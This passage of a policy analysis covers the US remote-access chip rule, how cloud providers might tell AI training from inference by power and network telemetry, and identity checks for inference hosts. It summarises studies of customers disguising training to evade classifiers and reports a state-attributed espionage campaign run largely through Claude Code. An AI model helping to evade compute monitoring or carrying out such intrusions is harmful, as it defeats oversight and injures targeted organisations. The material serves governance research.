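The preamble explains that the rule targets a level of computing power sufficient for "training or running" advanced models, although its opening summary mentions only training. The license requirement does not distinguish between them. If a restricted company rents more than 12 million TPP of covered chips at a foreign data center, the result depends on its work as follows:

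| Work | License needed |
|---|---|
| Pretraining a new model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Yes |
| Running a model | Yes |
| Simulations and other work without AI | Yes |
| Commercial recommender system only | No, if the supplier reports it |

For most of these customers, a data center only has to know who they are and how much capacity they have. Intermediaries are more difficult because the rule covers computing power that a data center provides "to or for" restricted companies. According to the preamble, this includes capacity rented to an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it.

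A Japanese developer might rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to fine-tune an open-weight model for a Chinese bank. The developer is not restricted and its ownership would raise no concern, but the data center would still have to ask what it is doing and for whom. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so this job appears to fall under the rule even though the preamble does not mention fine-tuning separately. Katten advises data centers to ask customers to state their intended use, including any model training, and to prohibit resale to restricted companies in their contracts.

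### Selling a model's output

Many customers use models without renting chips. They send requests to an inference host through an application programming interface (API), a connection between programs, and pay for the tokens the model processes. The wording that BIS and law firms quote from the rule leaves open whether selling model output to a restricted company this way counts as giving it access to computing power.

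The preamble's phrase "providing SI models" could include this service. ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the government's current term for AI.) The rule also covers indirect access, and it is meant to limit running models as well as training them. A Chinese company that buys billions of tokens a day gets much of the benefit it would get from renting the chips.

On the other hand, an API customer cannot choose what software the chips run and receives only the model's answers. Providing a model could mean handing over its weights. Wiley Rein notes that BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export if they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. The firm reads the new rule as narrowing that position without completely overturning it. Katten and Jones Day both say that the rule covers customers who provide or supply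 models to restricted companies, but neither says whether offering a model through an API counts.

If it does count, BIS would also have to explain how to measure it. Suppose an inference host rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and sells 1 percent of its output to a Chinese company:

| Reading of the rule | TPP counted | License needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output is not access to computing power | 0 | No |
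| Only the Chinese company's share counts | 158,000 | No |
| The host's whole rental counts | 15.8 million | Yes |

Under the second reading, the Chinese company would have to buy about 65 billion tokens a day to reach the threshold, assuming the same model and utilization as before. Under the third, almost any large host with even one restricted customer could need a license. These hosts could ask BIS for an advisory opinion or raise the question in their comments. None of these readings would cover an API that runs entirely on chips in the United States.

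### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems" because it considers them less of a threat to national security. Online stores and social media companies use these systems to rank or suggest products and content based on users' behavior. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and it cannot generate new text, images, video, software or other content, or incorporate a model that does. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the supplier must report to BIS the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP provided, and the checks performed.

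Katten found a conflict between the regulation and its preamble. The regulation exempts qualifying systems, but under the preamble, data centers may keep serving them for only 90 days without a license. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

Even if BIS resolves this conflict, the exemption makes the license trigger depend on the workload. Suppose a Chinese online store rents 2,000 H100s (about 32 million TPP) in Thailand. The exemption applies if the chips only rank products. If the store starts running a shopping chatbot on some of them, it no longer uses the computing power only for recommendations, and the whole rental may need a license. The store might also lose the exemption by adding a language model that reads product descriptions to improve its rankings, even if shoppers never see any generated text.

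The store could make any of these changes without ordering more chips or changing its corporate structure, so the ownership check and the capacity threshold would not reveal them. A data center that rents out bare machines would have to trust the store's description of its work or find a way to tell from outside what the chips are doing.

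## Telling training, fine-tuning and inference apart on rented hardware

A data center that rents out bare machines can measure how its customers use the chips, electricity and network connections it supplies, though it does not read their code. Workload classification means inferring from such measurements whether a customer is training, fine-tuning or running a model. It works well in tests where nobody tries to disguise their workload. Those tests are much weaker evidence of how well it would work on large commercial clusters, and weaker still for customers who want to hide what they are doing.

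### What a provider can see

The first detailed account of how a provider could do this came from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and read the privacy policies of several others. The data fall into four layers, each closer to the customer's work than the last:

| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
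|---|---|---|
| Billing | Chip type, number of chips, hours | Yes |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service running |
| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do |
| Workload | Code, training data, model settings | No, by design |

The machine layer is hard to observe on bare-metal servers, because the customer installs all the software and the provider has no monitoring program there. The provider controls the network and the power supply, so it can still observe the first two layers.

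### Why the three kinds of work look different

| What the provider sees | Pretraining a large model | Fine-tuning | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Thousands in one cluster | One to a few hundred | One to thousands, in small separate groups |
| Duration | Weeks or months | Hours or days | As long as the service has users |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regular | None to heavy | Light, unless one copy of the model spans several machines |
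| Traffic with the outside | Little | Little | Constant requests and replies |
| Power draw | High, with regular dips | Similar, for a shorter time | Rises and falls with demand |

Training creates traffic between machines because each group of machines processes different text, and the groups have to combine their gradients after every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 140 gigabytes per step. Copies of a model that serve different users have no gradients to combine. The thousand agents in the earlier example produce 50,000 tokens a second, or about 200 kilobytes of text.

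Fine-tuning is harder to identify from network traffic. A light job that trains 0.4 percent as many parameters has about 0.6 gigabytes of gradients to combine, and if it fits on a single server, it sends nothing to other machines. The network signal is therefore strongest for very large runs, which a provider can already identify from the bill, and weakest for small jobs, which the provider cannot identify that way.

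Power draw follows the same rhythm as network traffic. About once a second, the chips in a large training run stop computing to exchange results, and power drops by around 30 percent during each exchange. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how these facilities affect electricity networks, training holds thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months. Inference power varies randomly because users send requests when they like.

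Earlier sections used "utilization" to mean the fraction of a chip's peak operations that it performs, but the standard monitoring counter on Nvidia chips reports the fraction of time in which the chip is doing anything. A chip that generates text at 10 percent of its peak speed can therefore look almost fully busy on this counter. How the reading changes over time is more informative than its level, because training tends to keep the chips steadily busy and inference usually does not.

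### Where reinforcement learning blurs the difference

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts and training on them, so it produces both inference and training patterns. In the earlier example with 640,000 attempts, generation took more than half of the chip time, so a provider that sampled those chips at random moments would see inference more often than training.

Some developers run the two halves of the job on different machines. One group of chips then only generates text, and its only unusual features are that the text stays inside the data center and that new parameters arrive from time to time. A classifier could label every chip correctly and still misclassify the job unless the provider knows which groups of chips are working together.

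Ordinary inference can also resemble training. A company that runs a model over millions of stored documents doesn't have to wait for user requests, so it can process the documents in regular batches that keep its chips steadily busy.

### Estimating the type and the amount

Heim and colleagues proposed a procedure that starts with billing information. The provider lists the hardware configurations it rents out that could train a frontier model efficiently, which may be only a few. It then runs or simulates known workloads on each one and uses the measurements to set simple thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new measurements into categories. When a customer requests a listed configuration, the provider verifies the customer's identity, asks the customer to declare what the chips are for, and checks the declaration against the classifier's result. If the result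 is uncertain, staff follow up.

They treat the amount of compute as a separate question. A provider can estimate it from the bill, as in the earlier examples, or measure it from the chips' own operation counts or memory traffic. If the provider counts operations, it doesn't have to assume a utilization rate.

Even when a provider can't tell what kind of workload a customer is running, the total compute billed can rule out a 10^26 FLOP training run for nearly all customers. Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to record how fast customers use compute, because someone who trains a model in stages at several providers may stay under 10^26 FLOP at each one while using compute as fast as a frontier run does.

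The evidence that workloads could be classified was limited when Heim and colleagues wrote. They cited work on records from an MIT computing cluster, in which a classifier reached 95 percent accuracy. Ansari describes this as accuracy at identifying AI training, but Heim and colleagues report it as accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, which does not test whether a classifier can tell training from inference. They also warned that the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

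### What later studies measured

Rahman and Tajdari took up the question the MIT work had left open in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026). They carried out 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from laptop chips to the B200. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy across the whole dataset, including training they had disguised. It averaged 97.6 percent on ordinary workloads it had not seen before.

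The more important number for a reporting duty is the false-positive rate, the share of other work that the classifier mistook for training, which was 3.06 percent. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training. What these rates mean in practice depends on how common training is among a provider's customers:

| Customers training, per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
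|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 3% |
| 50 | 49 | 29 | 37% |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 86% |

The rates come from 30-second samples, and a provider could combine many samples from a long rental. That would remove chance errors, but a lawful workload that resembles training would still trigger the alarm.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They collected 930 five-second traces covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the software updated the parameters, because this step mostly moves data through memory.

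Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used only one. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) modeled the power draw of an entire facility. Their method looks for the once-a-second rhythm of training and tracks it as it drifts. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and falsely flagged 1 percent of samples that contained no training. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, so hourly electricity records would not be enough.

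All of this facility data was simulated, and the inference model had to be invented for lack of measurements. The main job also took 90 percent of the power available to AI work. A cloud company with hundreds of customers in one building would need meters on individual racks or servers to get comparable data.

| Study | Setting | Result without disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Up to 8 GPUs, readings from the chips | 97.6% accuracy on unfamiliar workloads |
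| Gargiulo and Kulp | One GPU, probe on the power cables | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility, one power meter | At least 96% of training detected |

None of these three studies tested whether a classifier can tell fine-tuning from pretraining, or treated reinforcement learning as a separate category. Rahman and Tajdari counted both fine-tuning and pretraining as training, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded their training traces by fine-tuning existing models. Kimpson and colleagues point out that if a facility is allowed to fine-tune models but not to train large ones, their detector would also detect the permitted fine-tuning. The inspector would then have to find out how big each job was.

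### Customers who disguise their work

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classification against deliberate evasion. The three later studies have begun to do so, with widely varying results. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught nearly all disguised training on several GPUs. In the hardest single-GPU cases, where the evader had been able to study an earlier version of the classifier, it caught only 43 to 87 percent when it had not trained on that disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99 percent of three unfamiliar disguises and 48 to 88 percent of a fourth. They raised the last figure to at least 98 percent by adding a rule, but they designed it with that disguise in mind.

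In the simulated facility, the most effective disguise went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13 percent of runs. In a small training experiment, the same technique needed 93 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. Rahman and Tajdari think that this kind of overhead favors the provider. They may be right about frontier developers, since nearly doubling the bill for a huge training run is a strong deterrent, but it deters much less when the job costs $58.

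No one has shown that detection is robust against a customer who disguises a workload. In every one of these tests, the same researchers devised the disguises and built the detector, and there are no published tests on a large commercial cluster with real customers. A provider checking its own customers can at least trust its own meters, whereas the treaty inspectors considered in two of the studies must worry that the data center's operator will falsify the readings.

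### Watching for unusual use and reading content

A provider learns little about risk from knowing that a customer is running a model, because a translation service and a hacking campaign can both use inference. Goemans and colleagues consider two ways to learn more. A provider could watch for unusual amounts of inference or inspect what customers ask the model to do.

The earlier examples support their doubt that misuse would stand out. A hundred of AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs would use only 3 percent of the tokens that the customer with 64 H100s could process in a month, and demand for an ordinary service can easily change by more than that from week to week. If heavier use of inference becomes normal, these runs will stand out even less. A security company looking for flaws in its clients' software would produce the same pattern as an attacker.

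Inspecting content could separate those cases. For models that a cloud company hosts itself, Goemans and colleagues describe an automated system that keeps and examines a log only when a highly precise filter finds signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. When a customer rents hardware and runs its own model, the provider receives no requests to filter. Goemans and colleagues say inspection might then depend on advances in confidential computing, and they question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable even with those advances.

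They see more promise in combining signals. If the content filter raised an alarm during a surge in compute, the provider might have grounds to read specific logs, unless the activity fitted the known business of a verified customer. Identity checks would then be useful during monitoring as well as in later investigations, because a provider that knows its customer is a security company can interpret the same surge differently. But the filter has to see the content, which the provider can't do on rented machines, so it would have only the surge to go on.

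### Declarations and proofs

A customer's declaration of its workload is easy to collect and gives the provider a claim to test. If a customer says it will serve a chatbot but its machines exchange gradients for three weeks, the provider can ask about the contradiction. A false declaration can also be grounds for closing the account. But measurements can only show that a customer declared the wrong kind of work, not whether a chatbot is for customer service or whether a fine-tuned model keeps its safeguards.

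This limit applies to the exemption for recommender systems in the US remote-access rule, because ranking products and generating text are both inference. The three studies were designed to detect training, so their accuracy figures don't indicate whether a provider could catch a store that declares product ranking but runs text generation.

Confidential computing could replace some declarations with proof. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner and can issue a signed statement about what is running inside. The H100 and many Intel and AMD data-center processors have one. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use this technology to prove that they ran a particular safety test, or did not train on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, developers had not fully validated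 these techniques in commercial use.

Such a proof covers only the chips and programs inside the protected environment. If a customer proved that its rented machines run an unaltered copy of Kimi K3, that would settle whether the customer falls under a model trigger, which power and network data cannot do. It would not show whether the model's agents are testing the customer's own network or attacking someone else's, or what the customer runs at another provider. The customer also chooses what to disclose, so a regulator that wants these proofs would have to make them a condition of renting the chips.

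### Which duties depend on classification

| Duty | Does the provider need to classify workloads? |
|---|---|
| Verify every account holder and its owners | No |
| Obtain a license above 12 million TPP | No, except for exempt work |
| Check customers whose total compute passes a threshold | No |
| Report training runs above 10^26 FLOP | Only for the few customers whose bills are large enough |
| Report fine-tuning | Yes, and no published test separates it from pretraining |
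| Report when a model's inference compute exceeds its training compute | Yes, and the provider must also identify the model |
| Apply extra checks to customers running a listed model | Classification is not enough, because it does not identify the model |

Large training runs are the easiest workloads to classify, because their signals are strong and there are few enough of these customers that a provider can have an engineer talk to each customer before it reports anyone.

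A duty to report fine-tuning has none of these advantages. The jobs are small and numerous, most flags could be false, and the customers of most concern have a reason to hide. Legislators who want to cover fine-tuning on rented hardware would do better to require the same checks for any workload above a given size.

A rule can instead cover all large rentals by default and let customers claim an exemption by submitting a declaration and whatever proof the hardware allows. The provider then uses classification only to decide which claims to question. This approach suits scientific simulation better than recommender systems, because researchers have at least tested whether classifiers can tell non-AI work from AI.

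## Who verifies whom when a customer serves models to others

A data center that rents chips to an inference host can check the host's owners, capacity and stated purpose without learning anything about the people who use the host's models. Those people, who may be the host's customers or others further down the chain, are the ones whose use matters. Large training runs rarely raise this problem, because the developer who rents the chips is usually the one whose plans matter.

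Suppose a host rents 1,000 H100s and serves an open-weight model with 50 billion active parameters to 20,000 accounts. At 10 percent utilization:

- 1,000 × 10^14 FLOP a second ÷ 10^11 FLOP per token = 1 million tokens a second, or 86 billion a day
- 86 billion ÷ 20,000 accounts = 4.3 million tokens a day for the average account

An account running the thousand agents from the earlier example would use 4.3 billion tokens a day, a thousand times the average but only 5 percent of the host's output. The host can see this account in its billing records, while the compute provider sees one customer with 1,000 busy chips.

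### Four ways to get access to a model

A customer that rents bare chips may run a model for its own staff or sell access to others, and the compute provider often cannot tell which.

With managed fine-tuning, the customer chooses a base model and uploads training data, and a platform runs the job. The platform starts the training itself and knows which model it is changing, so it doesn't have to infer the workload from power or network readings. If it lets the customer download the resulting model, it can't see how that copy is used.

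A company that hosts open-weight models runs them on chips it owns or rents and charges for the tokens they process. Customers use closed models in a similar way, but the developer keeps the weights. The developer can sell access through its own API or through a cloud marketplace, where a cloud company runs the model and bills the customer.

| Arrangement | Who knows the customer's identity | Who knows the model | Who can see the prompts | Who can measure the compute |
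|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chip rental | Compute provider knows the renter, and only the renter knows its users | Renter | Renter | Compute provider by chip-hours, renter by user |
| Managed fine-tuning | Platform | Platform | Platform holds the training data, and sees prompts only if it also serves the model | Platform |
| Hosted open-weight model | Host | Host | Host | Host by tokens, its compute provider by chip-hours |
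| Closed model, developer's API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Closed model, cloud marketplace | Cloud company | Cloud company and developer | Cloud company, and the developer if their contract allows | Cloud company |

In every row, the customer may be a company that builds the model into its own product, in which case only that company knows who the product's users are.

The table shows what each company could see, which may be more than it looks at. Nscale, for example, offers both hosted models and fine-tuning. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, customers are responsible for their prompts, training data and legal compliance, and Nscale says it cannot see the substance of their decisions about these. Yet Nscale runs the serving software and stores the training data, so the prompts and data pass through systems it controls.

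Early proposals for compute providers left out most of these services. Heim and colleagues excluded companies that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, although they thought the same methods could help if governments wanted to regulate such companies. Their definition included platforms that give customers enough freedom over how they use the hardware, so it might or might not cover managed fine-tuning. A law that used this definition would need a separate category to cover inference hosts.

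### What developers and hosts ask for now

OpenAI asks customers for more information as they seek more sensitive access. Customers can open a ChatGPT account without a phone number but must verify one to create their first API key, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*. In April 2025 the company announced a further check, Verified Organization, for access to some of its most advanced models. Singh wrote in *Business Standard* that the check required a government ID, and that each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days.

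By October 2026 this limit had become stricter. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says each person can verify only one account or organization. People must show a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Companies should be ready to provide their legal name, address, official documents and a description of their activities or intended use, which OpenAI may check against public registers. Customers who fail keep the access they already have. The check therefore works like a model trigger, because it controls access to particular models and features but does not decide who may have an account.

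OpenAI applies closer checks to hacking work. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program gives approved security professionals fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. The program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI added further levels in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By August it was called Daybreak and had two levels, Blue and Red. Red gives access to a specialized hacking model and requires separate approval from OpenAI. Individuals verify their own identities, while companies may go through a review of the whole organization.

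Individual members also need a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this requirement starts on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives existing individual users until October 1.

These checks can go wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI withdrew Blue access from some individual accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and asked users to apply again. In November, OpenAI said in *Request Daybreak Access* that it did not expect its requests for identification and professional details to prevent all misuse.

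Anthropic verifies the identity of some customers when they try to use certain capabilities or when its safety and integrity systems prompt it. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Ansari found that Anthropic's privacy policy already provided for such checks in May 2026.

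Neither company includes beneficial owners in its published list of the information it requests, though the official documents OpenAI asks for could reveal some of them. Each company would need to know the owners to add up usage that one owner has split across several accounts.

Google Cloud also logs all prompts and responses for models from other developers in its marketplace that it designates "Advanced AI". It keeps these logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The documentation that Ansari saved in May 2026 gave the limit as 60 days and named Anthropic's Claude Mythos among the models covered. Google Cloud's contract for this logging, the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, permits storage for up to 60 days, automated review and, where necessary, human review.

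Google's ordinary monitoring has wider exemptions. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from prompt logging by default, and others can ask to opt out. Large companies typically sign such agreements, so the exemption may cover many of the businesses that build models into products for their own customers.

Prompt logs are also kept for much less time than the two years that Commerce's 2024 proposal would require for identity records. Three months after an attack, an investigator could still learn who held an account but probably not what they had asked the model to do.

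The practices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't reliably indicate what smaller companies ask of their customers. Hosts of open-weight models have less reason to ask for ID voluntarily, because a customer who objects can get the same model elsewhere. Nscale's published list of responsibilities doesn't include verifying customers' identities, but the list doesn't cover Nscale's own chip rentals or other firms. A regulator would need to survey open-weight hosts and small GPU rental firms before assuming they share a standard.

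### Three places to put the duty

A legislator could put the whole duty on the compute provider, have the provider impose checks on the host by contract, or regulate the host directly.

| Stage | Provider checks only the host | Provider requires the host to check | Host has its own legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Provider identifies the host and its owners | Provider also reviews the host's procedures for checking customers | Host identifies its customers |
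| Renewal | Provider updates its file on the host | Provider audits a sample of the host's customer files | Host updates its customer files, and a regulator inspects them |
| Report | Provider reports the host's chips and chip-hours | Host tells the provider, which tells the government | Host reports the account, model and tokens directly |
| Enforcement | Provider cuts off the host | Provider cuts off the host | Host closes the account, or the regulator penalizes the host |

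If the provider checks only its direct customer, it checks the host with 1,000 chips but none of the host's 20,000 customers. This is enough when a company runs a model only for its own staff. When the company serves the public, the provider can report only that it uses a lot of compute, as any host would. Someone who would fail the provider's check can buy tokens from the host instead. If investigators later trace an attack to the host, they will learn only what the host chose to collect about the attacker.

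Governments have already tried to extend checks further down the chain. Commerce's 2024 proposal included such provisions for foreign resellers of cloud services, and the 2026 remote-access rule requires chip suppliers to ask about a data center's customer checks. To apply this approach to inference, the compute provider would write the checks into its contract with the host. At renewal, it might pick a hundred of the host's accounts and ask to see the identity documents and records of any follow-up.

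This approach gives the provider a job it is badly placed to do. The provider's main penalty is to cut off the host, which would also cut off the host's 20,000 customers because the host had mishandled a few of them. A host that rents from three providers could face three audits against three standards. Many cloud companies also sell access to models themselves, so a host would have to show its customer files to a competitor. A host that owns its chips has no compute provider to impose the checks.

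A direct duty on the host gives responsibility to the party that has the information. Ansari found that all four major services examined count tokens for every request and can separate internal reasoning tokens from the visible answer. A host can therefore calculate compute from the model and the token count, without assuming a utilization rate. On a cloud marketplace, the cloud company may need the developer's help, because developers often keep the number of active parameters secret.

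A host could apply full checks above a set amount of compute, as a provider could for chip rentals. For the host in the example, a threshold of 10^20 FLOP a day works out as follows:

- 10^20 FLOP ÷ 10^11 FLOP per token = 1 billion tokens a day
- 86 billion tokens ÷ 1 billion = at most 86 accounts above the threshold on any day

The account with a thousand agents would reach four times this threshold. An account running AISI's 50-million-token hacking tests would have to complete 20 in a day to reach it, so the threshold would miss someone who made only a few attempts. A model trigger would cover that person, but it would also cover far more customers.

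Regulating hosts would also mean regulating many more companies, some of them small and some in other countries. The law would have to define when a company that runs a model becomes a host. Selling access to outside customers is a clear test, but it would exclude a large company that lets its subsidiaries use a model for free. Regulating hosts also would not cover a customer who rents bare chips and runs a model alone, so the compute provider would still have to verify its direct customers.

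The two duties could work together without making providers audit hosts. At sign-up, the provider would ask whether the customer plans to serve models to others. If so, it would confirm that the customer had registered with the regulator as a host, and check again at renewal. Heim and colleagues similarly suggested that compute providers confirm that a deployed frontier system has the license or certification it needs. The provider would report an unregistered host, while a registered one would handle its own customer files and reports. A customer could still lie about serving others. Steady traffic with outside users might reveal this, but a company with thousands of employees could produce the same pattern.

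### Resale, shared accounts and software agents

Reselling access is often legitimate. A company that builds a shopping assistant on a host's API is reselling model output to its users, and the host sees one business account with millions of requests. The host has the same problem with this company that the compute provider had with the host. Ansari notes that OpenAI advises its API customers to verify their own users but leaves this to them.

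To limit the problem, the app company could attach a stable code to each user's requests. The host could then add up each user's tokens without learning any names, and ask the company to identify a user only if their total crossed the threshold. A dishonest company could give one heavy user many codes, so the host would still have to check the company itself and watch its total usage.

For its most sensitive services, OpenAI largely avoids the issue by banning resale. Under its trusted-access terms, customers may give access only to their own staff who need it, and may not share or sell it without written consent. The terms set no fixed renewal date, but customers must report any material change in the information they gave, and OpenAI can demand further documents at any time. Its government tier also bars approved customers from passing along requests from someone else, which is called proxying.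 Such a ban is reasonable for a specialized hacking model but would put an ordinary inference host out of business.

A contract cannot show who is using a shared account. OpenAI approves particular users as well as the organization, and a physical security key makes it harder for members to lend out their logins. API keys are easier to share because a program can use them without anyone signing in. Someone with a key could let any number of colleagues or strangers send requests through it, and all the requests would come from the same account. A host might notice an unusual mix of locations or working hours, but an international company would produce the same mix.

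Software agents complicate sign-up because an agent may be able to open an account without a person taking part. It can fill in a form, use an email address and pay with a card that someone has given it. A phone check adds little if the agent can receive text messages. A physical ID and a live selfie are harder for an agent to fake, but they show only that some person completed the check, not that this person controls the agent.

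Checking a person's ID once is also not enough, because one verified account can supply many agents. OpenAI, for example, asks for a phone number only for the first API key. A duty should therefore apply to the person or company responsible for the agents, with all their keys counted together. Hosts could let an agent open an account only under an owner who has already passed the check. If the agent then bought access from another host, that host would need to identify the same owner, which again raises the difficulty of matching customers across competing companies.

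### How far current tools could support a duty

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy is the broadest assessment of whether the tools for such duties exist. It covers 20 mechanisms for governing inference, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Ansari rated each on a four-point readiness scale, using documentation saved in May 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon's Bedrock. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure because its OpenAI service mostly repackages OpenAI's own.

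| Readiness | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Account identity, token counts, rate limits |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof that a model ran inside protected hardware |
| Needs more research | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a given model produced an output |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

Ansari counts 15 mechanisms as deployable because a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, even if the technology does not yet meet a regulator's needs. Account identity qualifies because all four companies can link requests to an authenticated account. Ansari distinguishes account identity from full customer verification.

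The ratings are based on companies' documentation, not on tests of their systems. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms for readiness. The two sets of ratings matched on five mechanisms and differed by one point on the other two, which is reasonable agreement on a small sample.

Ansari also judged how well each mechanism would work against developers, companies that deploy models, users, and people who fine-tune them, each at three levels of capability. The table shows the ratings, from low to high capability, for four mechanisms that a host might use:

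| Mechanism | Against users | Against companies that deploy models |
|---|---|---|
| Account identity and request tracing | Adequate, partial, inadequate | Adequate, partial, inadequate |
| Token counts for each request | Adequate, adequate, adequate | Inadequate, partial, inadequate |
| Access control for each customer | Adequate, adequate, partial | Adequate, partial, inadequate |
| Rate limits | Adequate, partial, partial | Adequate, partial, partial |

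Checking account identity works best against people who put little effort into hiding. A well-resourced user can presumably use a front company or borrowed documents. Token counts are still reliable in that case because the host measures them itself, but on their own they don't show who the user is or whether several accounts belong to the same person or group.

Some ratings are hard to explain. Ansari rates token counts as inadequate against a deploying company with low capability but partly effective against one with more, though one would expect the reverse. The taxonomy also treats account identity as not applicable to people who fine-tune models, on the grounds that they act before deployment. But fine-tuners on a managed platform have accounts like other customers, so an identity check at sign-up would cover them.

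Ansari rated 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against a state-level deployer and the other three (rate limits, signed records of an agent's actions, and proof from protected hardware) only partly effective. Most of the mechanisms depend on a cooperative platform, and a state can run models on its own infrastructure. It could also rent bare chips through a front company, and the compute provider's ownership check would then be the only identity check it faced.

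## What an extended duty would catch and miss

A verification duty can miss a customer because the customer falls below the trigger, another company sits between the customer and the compute provider, or no compute provider is involved. This section uses five hypothetical customers to show the effect of the trigger, and documented cases to show whether checking identity would have made a difference.

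### Five customers under five triggers

Assume that all the chips are H100s and that the thresholds are those used in earlier examples:

- Training: 10^26 FLOP in one run
- Cumulative: 10^23 FLOP a month for rented chips, counted at 40 percent utilization, and 10^20 FLOP a day for an account at an inference host
- Capacity: 12 million TPP, applied to every customer
- Model: a list of the leading open-weight models
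- Account: any account with a compute provider or a host

The table also assumes that hosts have their own duty to verify customers.

| Customer | Training | Cumulative | Capacity | Model | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pretraining a model on 20,000 chips | Only if the run lasts 145 days | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Team fine-tuning an open-weight model on 8 chips for a day | No | No | No | If the provider learns which model | Yes |
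| Inference host with 2,000 chips and thousands of users | No | Yes | Yes | If it serves a listed model | Yes |
| One of those users, running 1,000 agents | No | Yes, at the host | No | If the model is listed | Yes, at the host |
| Foreign-owned company renting 1,000 chips through an intermediary | No | Intermediary only | Intermediary only | If the provider learns which model | Intermediary only |

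Most surprisingly, the training trigger would miss the laboratory if its run lasted three months. At 40 percent utilization, 20,000 H100s perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and need 145 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In three months they would reach only 6.2 × 10^25. The same rental exceeds the capacity threshold 26 times over before any work begins, and it passes the monthly cumulative threshold in three and a half hours. The model trigger misses the laboratory because its model does not exist yet.

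The fine-tuning team performs about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.3 percent of the monthly threshold, and its eight chips have 1 percent of the capacity that would trigger a check. The model trigger would work on a managed platform. On bare machines, a team that wanted to remove a model's safeguards could claim to be using a different model, which would leave only the account trigger.

The host trains nothing, so it has no training compute to count. Its 2,000 chips have about 32 million TPP. Even if the provider measured actual use and found 10 percent utilization, the host's computation would be five times the monthly cumulative threshold.

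Whether the duty would catch the user with 1,000 agents depends on the host's threshold. The agents use 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP a day, more than four times the daily figure. If legislators had instead applied the monthly figure for rented chips to hosts, the user would reach only 13 percent of it. The user could also keep each account under the daily figure by dividing the agents equally among five accounts. The capacity trigger does not apply because the user has no chips of its own, and the agents need only about 50 of the host's. Without a duty on hosts, every cell in this row would be "No" because the compute provider has no account for this user.

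The foreign-owned company is easy to miss because it is a client of the intermediary that rents the chips, not an owner. The intermediary rents enough chips to meet the capacity and cumulative triggers, so the provider checks the intermediary and its beneficial owners, but even a perfect ownership check would not reveal a client. To find the company, the provider has to ask whom the intermediary is acting for. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule covers access through an intermediary, but only for companies linked to China and the other restricted places. A company owned in France or India could use the same arrangement without needing a license.

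If the intermediary rented 500 chips from each of two providers, it would stay under the capacity threshold at both but still exceed the cumulative threshold at each, which is a good reason to use the two triggers together.

### A spying campaign run on Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

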